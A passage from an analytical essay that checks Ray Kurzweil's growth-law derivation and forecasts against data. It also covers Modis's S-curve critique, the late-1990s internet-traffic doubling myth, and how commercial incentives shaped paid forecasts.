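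The 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, focuses more on information technology. In Kurzweil's later summary, its thesis is that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially through a succession of different technologies. This version is much easier to test. But it doesn't cover the origin of life or the invention of the wheel, which he used as evidence for the broader law and kept in the book.

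### The derivation

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

He starts by assuming that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

Kurzweil assumes that each addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. He calls this conservative because innovations often multiply one another. For example, a circuit that doubles a computer's speed and a processor design that doubles it again make it four times as fast.

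He then assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, since engineers with better computers can design the next ones faster:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially, and so does computing power.

Exponential growth here depends on the assumption that doubling computing power exactly doubles the speed of discovery, however much people already know. Discoveries might instead become harder to make, or each might lead to several others. The table shows what happens to a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year.

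| Effect of doubling computing power on the speed of discovery | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| Multiplies it by 2 (Kurzweil's assumption) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,000 |
| Multiplies it by 4 | 2 | no finite value | – | – |

After five years the three cases are still close together. Kurzweil works through the hyperbolic case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because it did not match his data. So choosing between the cases requires data, and the derivation cannot serve as independent support for the trend.

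The last step adds money. Kurzweil assumes that spending on computation, N, grows exponentially at a rate c₄, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = c₃e^(c₄t)

The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1))

The 2001 essay contains a mistake. Its formula simplifies to an exponent in t², so the growth rate rises by equal amounts each year rather than exponentially. The 2005 appendix corrects this.

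Suppose that computing power doubles every two years at first and that spending doubles every ten. After ten years, computing power doubles every year, and after twenty, it doubles every six months. Over those twenty years it grows about 3.3 million times, compared with about 1,000 times if spending had stayed constant. This result assumes that doubling spending always doubles the rate of discovery.

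Kurzweil's own figures suggest that growth in spending speeds up computing much less than his model assumes. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years. His model would produce that curve if spending grew by only 1.2 percent a year. Yet his essay reports that the money invested in high-technology companies had increased more than a thousandfold in 25 years. Investment in such companies is not the same as spending on computation, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

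In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the value of a network. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, estimated that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this was too high and preferred n log n. A growth rate proportional to n log n gives the case that Ord analysed, which stays finite at every date, while one proportional to n² gives a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

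Kurzweil's growth law has no mathematical singularity. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential curves. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he used "singularity" as a comparison with a black hole's event horizon, past which it is hard to see, and not to mean a point of infinity.

### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. It covers five technologies: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Kurzweil found that computing power per dollar doubled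 every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil used the chart to answer the objection that Moore's law must end. He agreed that it would, no later than 2019. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, and engineers switch to another when one approaches its limit, so the overlapping curves keep the overall trend exponential. Such switches had happened four times, which is evidence for his view but does not guarantee that a successor will always be ready in time and cheap enough. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, and AI processors depend on those stacks, but nanotube processors have not replaced silicon ones.

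The projection beyond 2000 also uses a different measure from the historical data. Kurzweil assumed that future computers would mostly do the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought the forecast dates forward by about six years. Kurzweil discloses this in the essay, but a reader looking only at the chart would see one continuous curve.

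Kurzweil published the formula for the curve, so readers can compare it with later hardware. For 2025, it gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale that January for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, roughly 1/900 of that figure. Nvidia also advertises 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the least precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, which is still only 1/28 of the formula's figure. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve these gaps.

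Computing power per dollar has continued to grow exponentially, but the growth has not kept accelerating. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) studied 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that the calculations per second a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil wrote as late as 2012 that the trend was speeding up, and his formula implies a doubling every eleven months by 2025.

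### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a chart of milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as billions of years of continuous acceleration.

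Many of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecasting consultant. He had collected 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped those that were close together into 28 combined milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) openly acknowledges the data's weaknesses. He had guessed one of the timelines himself and added the dates to another. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

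His list shows where the straight line comes from. Modis counted the years back from 2000.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Wait as a share of the time left until 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
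| Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, car and aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |

In 25 of the 27 intervals on the full list, the wait for the next milestone was between 35 and 70 percent of the time left until 2000. Waits that are always about half of the remaining time form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Taken literally, that line means milestones would come infinitely fast in 2000, 45 years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

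A simpler explanation is that the people who compiled the timelines lived around 2000. People know the recent past in detail and pick out only a few events from the remote past. Anyone who lists about the same number of events for each tenfold stretch of time will get this line, whatever happened in history. A scholar in 1500 who listed printing, gunpowder, the fall of Rome and the Flood would have found an acceleration that peaked in 1500. Modis's method strengthened the effect, because he grouped the milestones using intervals that get longer further back in time.

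Logarithmic axes also make errors hard to see. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, getting a date wrong by a factor of two moves the point by only 3 percent of the axis's length.

Accused of picking convenient events, Kurzweil replied that he had used 15 lists by different compilers. This reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but all the compilers looked back from about the same date, so they may all have overrated recent events. Modis raised the same doubt in an afterthought to his chapter, after a woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either one was. Tools changed faster in the nineteenth century than in the Stone Age, but how much faster cannot be measured from this chart.

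### Modis and the S-curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2006, and in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) he recalled thinking he was the first to discover the subject until he found that a "cult" had grown up around it. His main argument is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics and the sales of new products all follow S-curves instead.

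Modis also tried to estimate how much growth was left. An S-curve and the matching exponential differ by 15 percent when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. A trend that is just beginning to fall below an exponential can therefore grow about sevenfold before it reaches its ceiling. Modis applied this to the "knee" of the curve that Kurzweil said technology was approaching, and concluded that the remaining growth was too small to cause a Singularity. But the calculation works only if the slowdown has started. If a trend still fits an exponential, the ceiling could be a hundred or a billion times higher than the current level.

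Kurzweil complains, in a reply that accompanies Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, that Modis took the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and used it against a claim Kurzweil had never made. Kurzweil had written that individual technologies level off while the overall trend continues. Modis answers in the chapter that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit but puts it trillions of times above the computing of 2012. Their remaining disagreement is therefore about how high the curve rises before it levels off, which neither of them can determine from the data.

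Kurzweil also objected that most of Modis's examples, such as economic output, car accidents and the number of internet users, do not measure information technology and have nothing to do with his thesis. This is fair about the car accidents. But the 2001 essay used the growing number of internet hosts as evidence for the law, and the 2005 appendix says that the power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially, so Kurzweil cannot dismiss internet use and economic output as irrelevant when they level off.

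Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. In the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS threatened the survival of the species, he fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths and predicted that they would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. The share followed his curve until about 1995, then fell as medication improved. Modis treats this decline as a separate, downward S-curve. He was badly wrong about the internet. He wrote that American use had already reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, that European use would not rise much above 67 percent, and that use in the rest of the world would level off at 33 percent within ten years. Use in the United States later passed 90 percent, and about three quarters of the world's people were online by 2025.

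Modis could say that the later growth belongs to a new S-curve, since he had expected one to begin after a decade of slow growth. That answer has the same weakness as Kurzweil's succession of technologies, because Modis can start another curve whenever a trend exceeds its ceiling, much as Kurzweil can wait for the next technology when a trend stops.

S-curves also depend heavily on the choice of dates. Modis fitted one to world population from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling of no more than about ten billion people. Another, fitted to the years 0 to 2000, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion.

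Both men were partly wrong about chips. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012. In 2024, each of the two pieces of silicon in its Blackwell processor had 104 billion, almost 15 times as many. Modis's ceiling was too low, but the number doubled only about every three years, which is slower than Moore's law.

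Modis got a clearer test by fitting both curves to the milestone data. The exponential predicted new milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Twenty years later, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the first three had appeared, and suggested that advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology might together form the 2033 milestone. Somebody else might count deep learning or gene editing as one of the missing three, so that finding depends on judgement, but no reasonable count would show a milestone every six days.

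Vinge replied to Modis that the two main questions are how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. The spacing of milestones since the Big Bang does not settle either one.

Modis also sold forecasts. He founded Growth Dynamics, a strategic forecasting and management consulting firm, which published the second edition of his book *Predictions*. He stood to gain customers if managers believed that S-curves could predict their markets, just as Kurzweil stood to gain speaking fees if people believed in exponential growth. Readers who discount one man's claims for this reason should also discount the other's.

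### Allen and Greaves on the complexity of the brain

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also funded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves questioned whether better hardware would lead to intelligence in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that a Singularity on Kurzweil's schedule would require brain science to accelerate massively. They expected it to slow down instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become.

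AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get that software by understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain is too slow because of the complexity brake. Copying it also requires understanding how its parts behave. AI research was neither close to building an equivalent nor speeding up. AI Impacts points out that the conclusion needs some measure of how fast these fields were moving and how far they had to go, but Allen and Greaves described these only qualitatively.

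Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, said that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said he wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and then use those methods to guide AI design. He thus accepted that his approach required a lot of understanding, and he disagreed with Allen mainly about how soon it would come.

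Kurzweil's evidence that software was also improving included a report to the US president in which the mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The speedup is impressive, but mathematicians had already defined the problem exactly, so it is weak evidence about how quickly anyone would discover how to write a program that thinks.

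AI progress since then has contradicted both accounts of how it would happen. By March 2026 one AI model had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and its developers did not need a deep scientific understanding of cognition to build it. They trained very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which meant building AI from scratch, an approach Allen and Greaves had thought especially unpromising. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI, because AI progress did not depend on advances in neuroscience.

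Kurzweil's preferred route, copying the brain's methods from detailed scans, was not the one that worked either. He deserves credit for coming closer in another passage of the 2001 essay, which proposed training massively parallel neural nets and then having computers read all of the world's literature. But he described this as one of several possible approaches and called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario".

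### The cost of each doubling, and the demand for it

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues measured the growing difficulty of research, which Allen and Greaves had only described. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by research effort, and calculated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the end of their data each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as at the start. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

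This finding is a serious problem for the second half of Kurzweil's derivation. If the speed of discovery were proportional to spending, as he assumed, 18 times the research effort would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at two years. The extra effort only kept progress from slowing down. The same diminishing returns would explain why high-technology investment grew so much faster than Kurzweil's fitted curve.

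Progress can continue while research productivity falls, as long as effort grows to make up for it. Until recently that meant training and paying more people. If AI systems do the research, effort can grow as fast as companies can buy computers, which was Solomonoff's idea in 1985. METR's November 2026 report that models were rapidly getting better at AI research makes this more plausible than it was in 2020. Progress would accelerate only if effort grew faster than ideas became harder to find.

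Growth in computing power also depends on demand. Modis expected demand to run out, as it had for thinner pocket calculators. Kurzweil disagreed, citing his experience with speech recognition software. Each more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version was worth perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and his company could not give away the one before that. He wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop this process.

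In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he republished in October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin analyzed the issue in terms of elasticity, the response of demand to price. If the price of computing halves and customers buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more in total. Computing then takes up a growing share of the economy, and more of the economy improves at the pace of chips. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter. Computing then becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy continues at its old pace. Quiggin thought that demand so far had responded just strongly enough for computing's share to grow. He took the possibility of very rapid growth seriously but did not give it a definite probability.

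The AI boom has so far favoured the high-growth case. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, even though a given amount of computing costs far less than in 2005. But part of that spending is a bet on future customers, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than proven demand.

Kurzweil noticed in 2001 that belief in his law could be worth money. His essay opens by jokingly promising readers $40 trillion, a figure based on his estimate that share prices would about triple if investors generally accepted his view of growth. Such a rise would have given technology companies more capital, and in his model, spending it would make the forecast come true sooner.

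### Dates that did not move

Kurzweil expects AI to match people at every task by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. His growth curve is finite at every date, so the curve alone does not determine 2045, and he had to choose a threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for all human brains together. A year's spending of $1 trillion would then buy a billion times that amount, which he considered a big enough change to call the Singularity. The book's appendix gives a date of about 2049 for the $1,000 machine.

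Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. A review for the Cato Institute puts the Singularity at around 2045 and notes that he is now a principal researcher and "AI visionary" at Google, which sells AI.

If Kurzweil's dates depended on the price of computing, they should now be much later. The 2025 graphics card would have to improve by a factor of almost two trillion to reach the threshold behind 2045. That takes about 41 doublings, or roughly a hundred years at one every two and a half years. The forecast for 2029 looks far more reasonable than this calculation suggests, because companies have spent much more on computing and found better ways to train AI models. Kurzweil's model includes rising investment, and he often wrote about better software. But the smooth curve he presented as the basis of his precise dates no longer leads to them.

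## Paid forecasts checked against outcomes, 1997 to 2020

Forecasts for 2029 and 2045 can't be checked yet, but two older sets of forecasts by people with something to sell can. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies told customers and investors how fast the internet was growing. In 1999, Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In both cases, most of the errors favored the forecasters. Optimists with nothing to sell might have made many of the same errors, so attributing them to commercial motives requires knowing who believed what and when.

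### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, was one of the largest operators of internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks. In the late 1990s, people in the industry repeated, citing UUNET, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, checked this against the available data in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year.

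| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 2,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 8-fold |

If a company doubled its network capacity every 100 days for three years while traffic doubled every year, it would end up with about 250 times the capacity it needed. Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, for any annual growth between 70 and 150 percent, but even at 150 percent, traffic would grow only about 16-fold in three years.

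Backbone companies did not publish their traffic, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate it. The public exchange points, where these companies exchanged traffic, carried about 4 billion bits per second in December 1997, up from 1.6 billion in mid-1996. They guessed that about 30 percent of all backbone traffic passed through these points, and warned that their estimates had a large margin of error. But an error in that guess could hardly have hidden a doubling of traffic every 100 days. At that rate, total traffic would have grown roughly 40-fold in those 17 or 18 months, while traffic through the exchanges grew two and a half times. For both to be true, the exchanges' share would have had to fall from about 30 percent to about 2 percent.

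In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko added a check that required only simple arithmetic. At the end of 1994, the American backbone, which the government still funded and measured carefully, carried about 15 terabytes a month. Many people by then said that traffic was doubling every three months. Six years at that rate would have multiplied traffic by 17 million. Divided among 500 million users, that would have been 1.5 million bits per second each, around the clock. Most users had modems that could handle 28,000 bits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

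The claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, which is a doubling every 110 days. Growth then fell back to its earlier rate of about 100 percent a year. Someone who had measured only those two years could have announced a 100-day doubling in good faith, but the figure would have been out of date within months.

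### From one company's network to a government statistic

UUNET's own figure seems instead to have described the size of its network, which the company calculated by multiplying the speed of each line by its length and adding up the results. Mike O'Dell, its chief scientist, said in a talk at Stanford University, *The future of the Internet* (O'Dell, 2000), that this was the number UUNET meant when it said its network doubled "every four months or so". By his figures, it rose from about 38,000 units in mid-1998 to a little over 250,000 in mid-1999. That is an increase of six or seven times, slightly less than the eightfold increase that doubling every four months would produce.

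That number measures capacity, and a company can lay lines faster than its customers fill them. Odlyzko found that capacity on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States grew by 165 percent a year, while traffic grew by 88 percent. WorldCom showed signs of a similar gap. In an early 1998 interview, its chief operating officer, John Sidgmore, said that internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET had not cut its prices by anything close to a factor of five, so both statements could be right only if something unusual was happening in the network.

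The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days reached the public through a series of documents that Odlyzko (2010) later listed in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list of network engineers. Inktomi, which sold software for relieving congested networks, published a white paper that attributed the claim to O'Dell. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* cited the white paper. The report stated the rate as fact on page 2, with only an endnote, but on page 8 it wrote that UUNET "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days". The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". In *Internet Info for Real People*, a newspaper column from that May, Curt (1998) wrote that quotations from the report had "ricocheted through mass media" and that the sentence about traffic doubling was the one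 that stuck.

By the time the Commerce Department published the figure, a claim about the capacity of UUNET's network had become a claim about traffic on the whole internet, and a supplier's estimate had become a government finding. Readers who would have discounted the figure from UUNET had less reason to discount it from the department. It did not own a backbone, but the figure fitted its report on how information technology was driving the economy.

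Others repeated the claim to investors. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. When Level 3, which sold fibre-optic capacity, presented its results for the third quarter of 2000, its head, James Crowe, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand over the next few years. Odlyzko observed that such a shortage would have been very profitable for carriers like Level 3.

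Not every analyst accepted it, and investors who looked could find better estimates. The consulting firm RHK estimated growth at 200 percent a year, which was still too high but implied only a 27-fold increase in three years. A joint study by the bank J. P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey, which drew partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work, put growth close to 100 percent.

Companies based very large plans on the assumption of explosive growth. O'Dell told a Stanford audience that UUNET had spent $400 million on capacity under the Atlantic, and that its next upgrade would need four times as many lasers of one kind as the world could make in a year. The network had grown a millionfold between 1993 and 1999, and he assumed it would have to grow by a further factor of one million to ten million in the next five years. He treated this as a precaution, saying that his job was to have the capacity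 ready if customers needed it and that "it's the job of the sales people to make sure we need it".

Odlyzko thinks the claim that traffic was growing fast helped inflate the bubble in optical networking shares, and perhaps the wider bubble in technology shares. When the bubble burst, a great deal of fibre lay unused and many of the companies that had installed it went bankrupt. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after revealing an accounting fraud that misstated its costs and profits, not its traffic. The traffic claim was only one cause of the overbuilding. Cheap capital and competition for routes would have led companies to lay too much fibre even if they had expected slower growth.

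### Who believed it, and who kept quiet

In 2010 Odlyzko asked the engineers on the mailing list what they had thought at the time. His summary of their replies, *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), describes two groups. People who had entered the industry late or had worked for small internet providers tended to take the claim seriously. One of them remembered traffic growing a thousandfold in two years, faster than doubling every 100 days. Engineers who had started earlier and worked on large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see the traffic that other companies exchanged with them, and they heard from salespeople and suppliers who was buying what.

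The two groups differed mainly in how much of the internet they could see. An engineer at a small provider who saw its traffic grow rapidly had an honest reason to believe that traffic was growing rapidly elsewhere too. Financial interest doesn't explain this division well, because both groups worked in the industry and gained from its boom.

Self-interest better explains why the engineers who knew the claim was false did not say so publicly. Managers at Genuity, another backbone company, decided that contradicting the claim would make investors suspect that Genuity was losing market share. Some engineers did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful inside their own companies, because nobody looked closely at an expansion plan when they believed the internet was growing so fast.

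Odlyzko saw this at AT&T at the end of 2000, when he met the managers of its internet service. They had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year, and he persuaded them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, not shrinking as they had thought. Yet many of them seemed disappointed. They had believed in the boom, and a falling market share had been a good argument for a bigger budget. Odlyzko saw a parallel in a misconception about how heavily companies used their data networks. Top managers thought that congestion was the rule, but most networks were lightly used, and engineers found it easier to get upgrades approved if they did not explain this. He wrote of that case that "few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions." The silence about traffic growth had a similar effect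 to the invented conference for AI server customers, where the talks were honest but the audience still got a distorted picture.

Some false claims also came from carelessness. In March 2000 the executive chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, when the exchange's own statistics showed it taking more than 200 days. This was probably not a calculated deception, because anyone could check the claim against the statistics.

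Whether UUNET deceived anyone is still disputed. In the same discussion, Yu (2010), who had worked there, recalled the claim as a statement about UUNET's own traffic, based on figures from a limited period. She wrote that it was unfair to assume O'Dell had misled the public on purpose if a short burst of growth had thrown off the forecast. Odlyzko answered that, as far as he knew, O'Dell and Sidgmore had spoken only about capacity. Under either account, the false statement about the whole internet could have arisen without a lie. But the Commerce Department named UUNET as its source in April 1998, and the first clear correction on Odlyzko's list is an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell said traffic was doubling each year. UUNET sold network capacity, so it had little to gain from correcting the mistake sooner.

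### The settlement of 2003

Investigators documented a conflict of interest among Wall Street's telecommunications analysts. The analysts advised the public on whether to buy telecommunications companies' shares and bonds, and the investment banks that employed them earned fees when the companies issued those securities. In April 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the attorney general of New York and other regulators.

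The regulators found that the firms had let their investment bankers influence what analysts published and were paid. They charged three of the firms, Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney, with publishing fraudulent research. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to separate research from banking, to stop paying analysts according to banking revenue, and to buy independent research for their customers for five years.

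Jack Grubman, Salomon's telecommunications analyst, paid $15 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. In a 2001 email, he had written that most of the bank's clients in the sector were "going to zero" and that he had wanted to lower his ratings months earlier but "got huge pushback from banking".

The email is much stronger evidence of motive than anything in the traffic story, because it records a private opinion that differed from the published one and gives the reason for the difference. Optimism can't explain the difference, since Grubman was no longer optimistic by then. Nobody has produced a similar document from UUNET. But the settlement was about share ratings, and it doesn't show that conflicted firms got every number wrong. J. P. Morgan was one of the ten firms, and its study with McKinsey had been right about traffic.

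### Kurzweil's businesses

Kurzweil earned money from his forecasts in several ways. In the Fortune profile *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, O'Keefe (2007) reported that he charged $25,000 for a speech and had given 40 in the previous year, which comes to $1 million. He had written five books and was working on two films, a documentary about himself and an adaptation of *The Singularity Is Near*. Besides its $15,000 course for executives, Singularity University charged $25,000 for a ten-week graduate programme in 2010. Google and NASA initially helped to fund it, according to Success, and Google hired Kurzweil in 2013, after he approached its co-founder Larry Page for an investment.

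He also sold dietary supplements through Ray & Terry's Longevity Products. His 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* advises readers to stay healthy until medicine can stop ageing. For a 60-year-old customer, this plan makes sense only if the medicine arrives within a few decades. Predicting an early date therefore helps to sell the supplements, even if they do some good in the meantime.

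Kurzweil's hedge fund was less closely connected with the Singularity. He founded FatKat in 1999 to find patterns in financial markets by computer, and its investors included the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. A fund loses money when its predictions fail, so its returns could have been a hard test of his skill, though at a different kind of forecasting. But the fund had traded for only about a year when O'Keefe asked about its returns, and Kurzweil declined to disclose them, citing securities rules.

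Kurzweil also stood to lose some money if one of his forecasts was wrong. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, less than his fee for one speech, that a machine would pass as human by 2029.

### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes 2009 in short, present-tense statements. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. He wrote that 89 of the 108 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By his count, another 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years early, and 1, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 94 percent.

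That October, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the predictions one at a time in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and the total had risen to 147. King (2011), in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, quotes him as rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Although the book had not changed, his success rate had fallen from 94 to 86 percent within ten months, mostly because 14 more predictions were in the "partially correct" group. Such a count depends on how the scorer divides the text into separate predictions, since a paragraph of connected statements has no natural divisions.

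Rennie's article in IEEE Spectrum appeared late that year and used the earlier tally. He granted that Kurzweil was very well informed and good on trends, but complained that the clearest successes were unoriginal and the rest had too many loopholes. The French government had been handing out free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Admirers still praised Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks.

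To show the loopholes, Rennie examined how Kurzweil had defended the statements that Anissimov questioned. Kurzweil had predicted in the book that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. He maintained that many if not most chips already were three-dimensional, but a 2008 market survey projected that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest of the chip market by 2015. The book also described eyeglasses that projected images into the eye. Kurzweil answered that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that telephone translation would be in common use, and he defended this by citing smartphone apps released at the end of 2009.

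Rennie noticed that these defences conflict, since Kurzweil asked critics not to read him too literally but relied on his exact wording when it helped him. Rennie also wondered how the tally counted the predictions of self-driving cars on intelligent highways and of uninterrupted growth in the American economy and stock market until 2019, which had looked doubtful since the crash of 2008.

In the passage King quotes, Kurzweil replied to his critics that anyone could produce a biased analysis by focusing on the few failures and leaving out the majority of predictions that had come true. This is a fair objection to Anissimov's list of seven, and to some extent to Rennie's article. Kurzweil's published reply to Rennie also emphasised the word "foolproof", which was an editor's mistake. IEEE Spectrum apologised and explained that Rennie had never used it. But the charge of selective examples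 can't fully answer the criticism, because Kurzweil had counted the eyeglasses and the chips as correct on his own list.

### A dozen computers on the body

A prediction's score can depend heavily on how the scorer interprets it. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", and that a network would link these computers.

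An imaginary commuter in 2009, better equipped than most, carries a laptop, a smartphone, a wireless earpiece, a music player and a bank card with a chip. The laptop's processor has two cores, the units that carry out instructions, and each of the other devices has one.

| What counts as a computer | Number in 2009 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A device in a network on the body (phone and earpiece) | 2 | False |
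| Any device with a processor | 5 | False |
| Each core of each processor | 6 | False in 2009, true a few years later |

Kurzweil chose the last reading, counting each core as a computer. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, he wrote that devices were beginning to have "2, 4, 8… computers each in them", so people would exceed a dozen very soon, and that one could argue this was already typical. He was right that the number of cores would grow. An eight-core phone and a four-core laptop together have a dozen. By his definitions, that makes the prediction at least essentially correct, but it is wrong on either of the stricter readings.

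The strict reading is fairer because it is how a reader in 1999 would have understood the book. A manufacturer who relied on the book would have designed a network for twelve separate gadgets, then found customers carrying two that needed to be connected. This matters especially for Kurzweil, who says he took up forecasting to time inventions. Rennie made the same point about anyone who had planned a product around automatic chauffeurs or widespread speech translation.

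### The volunteers' scores

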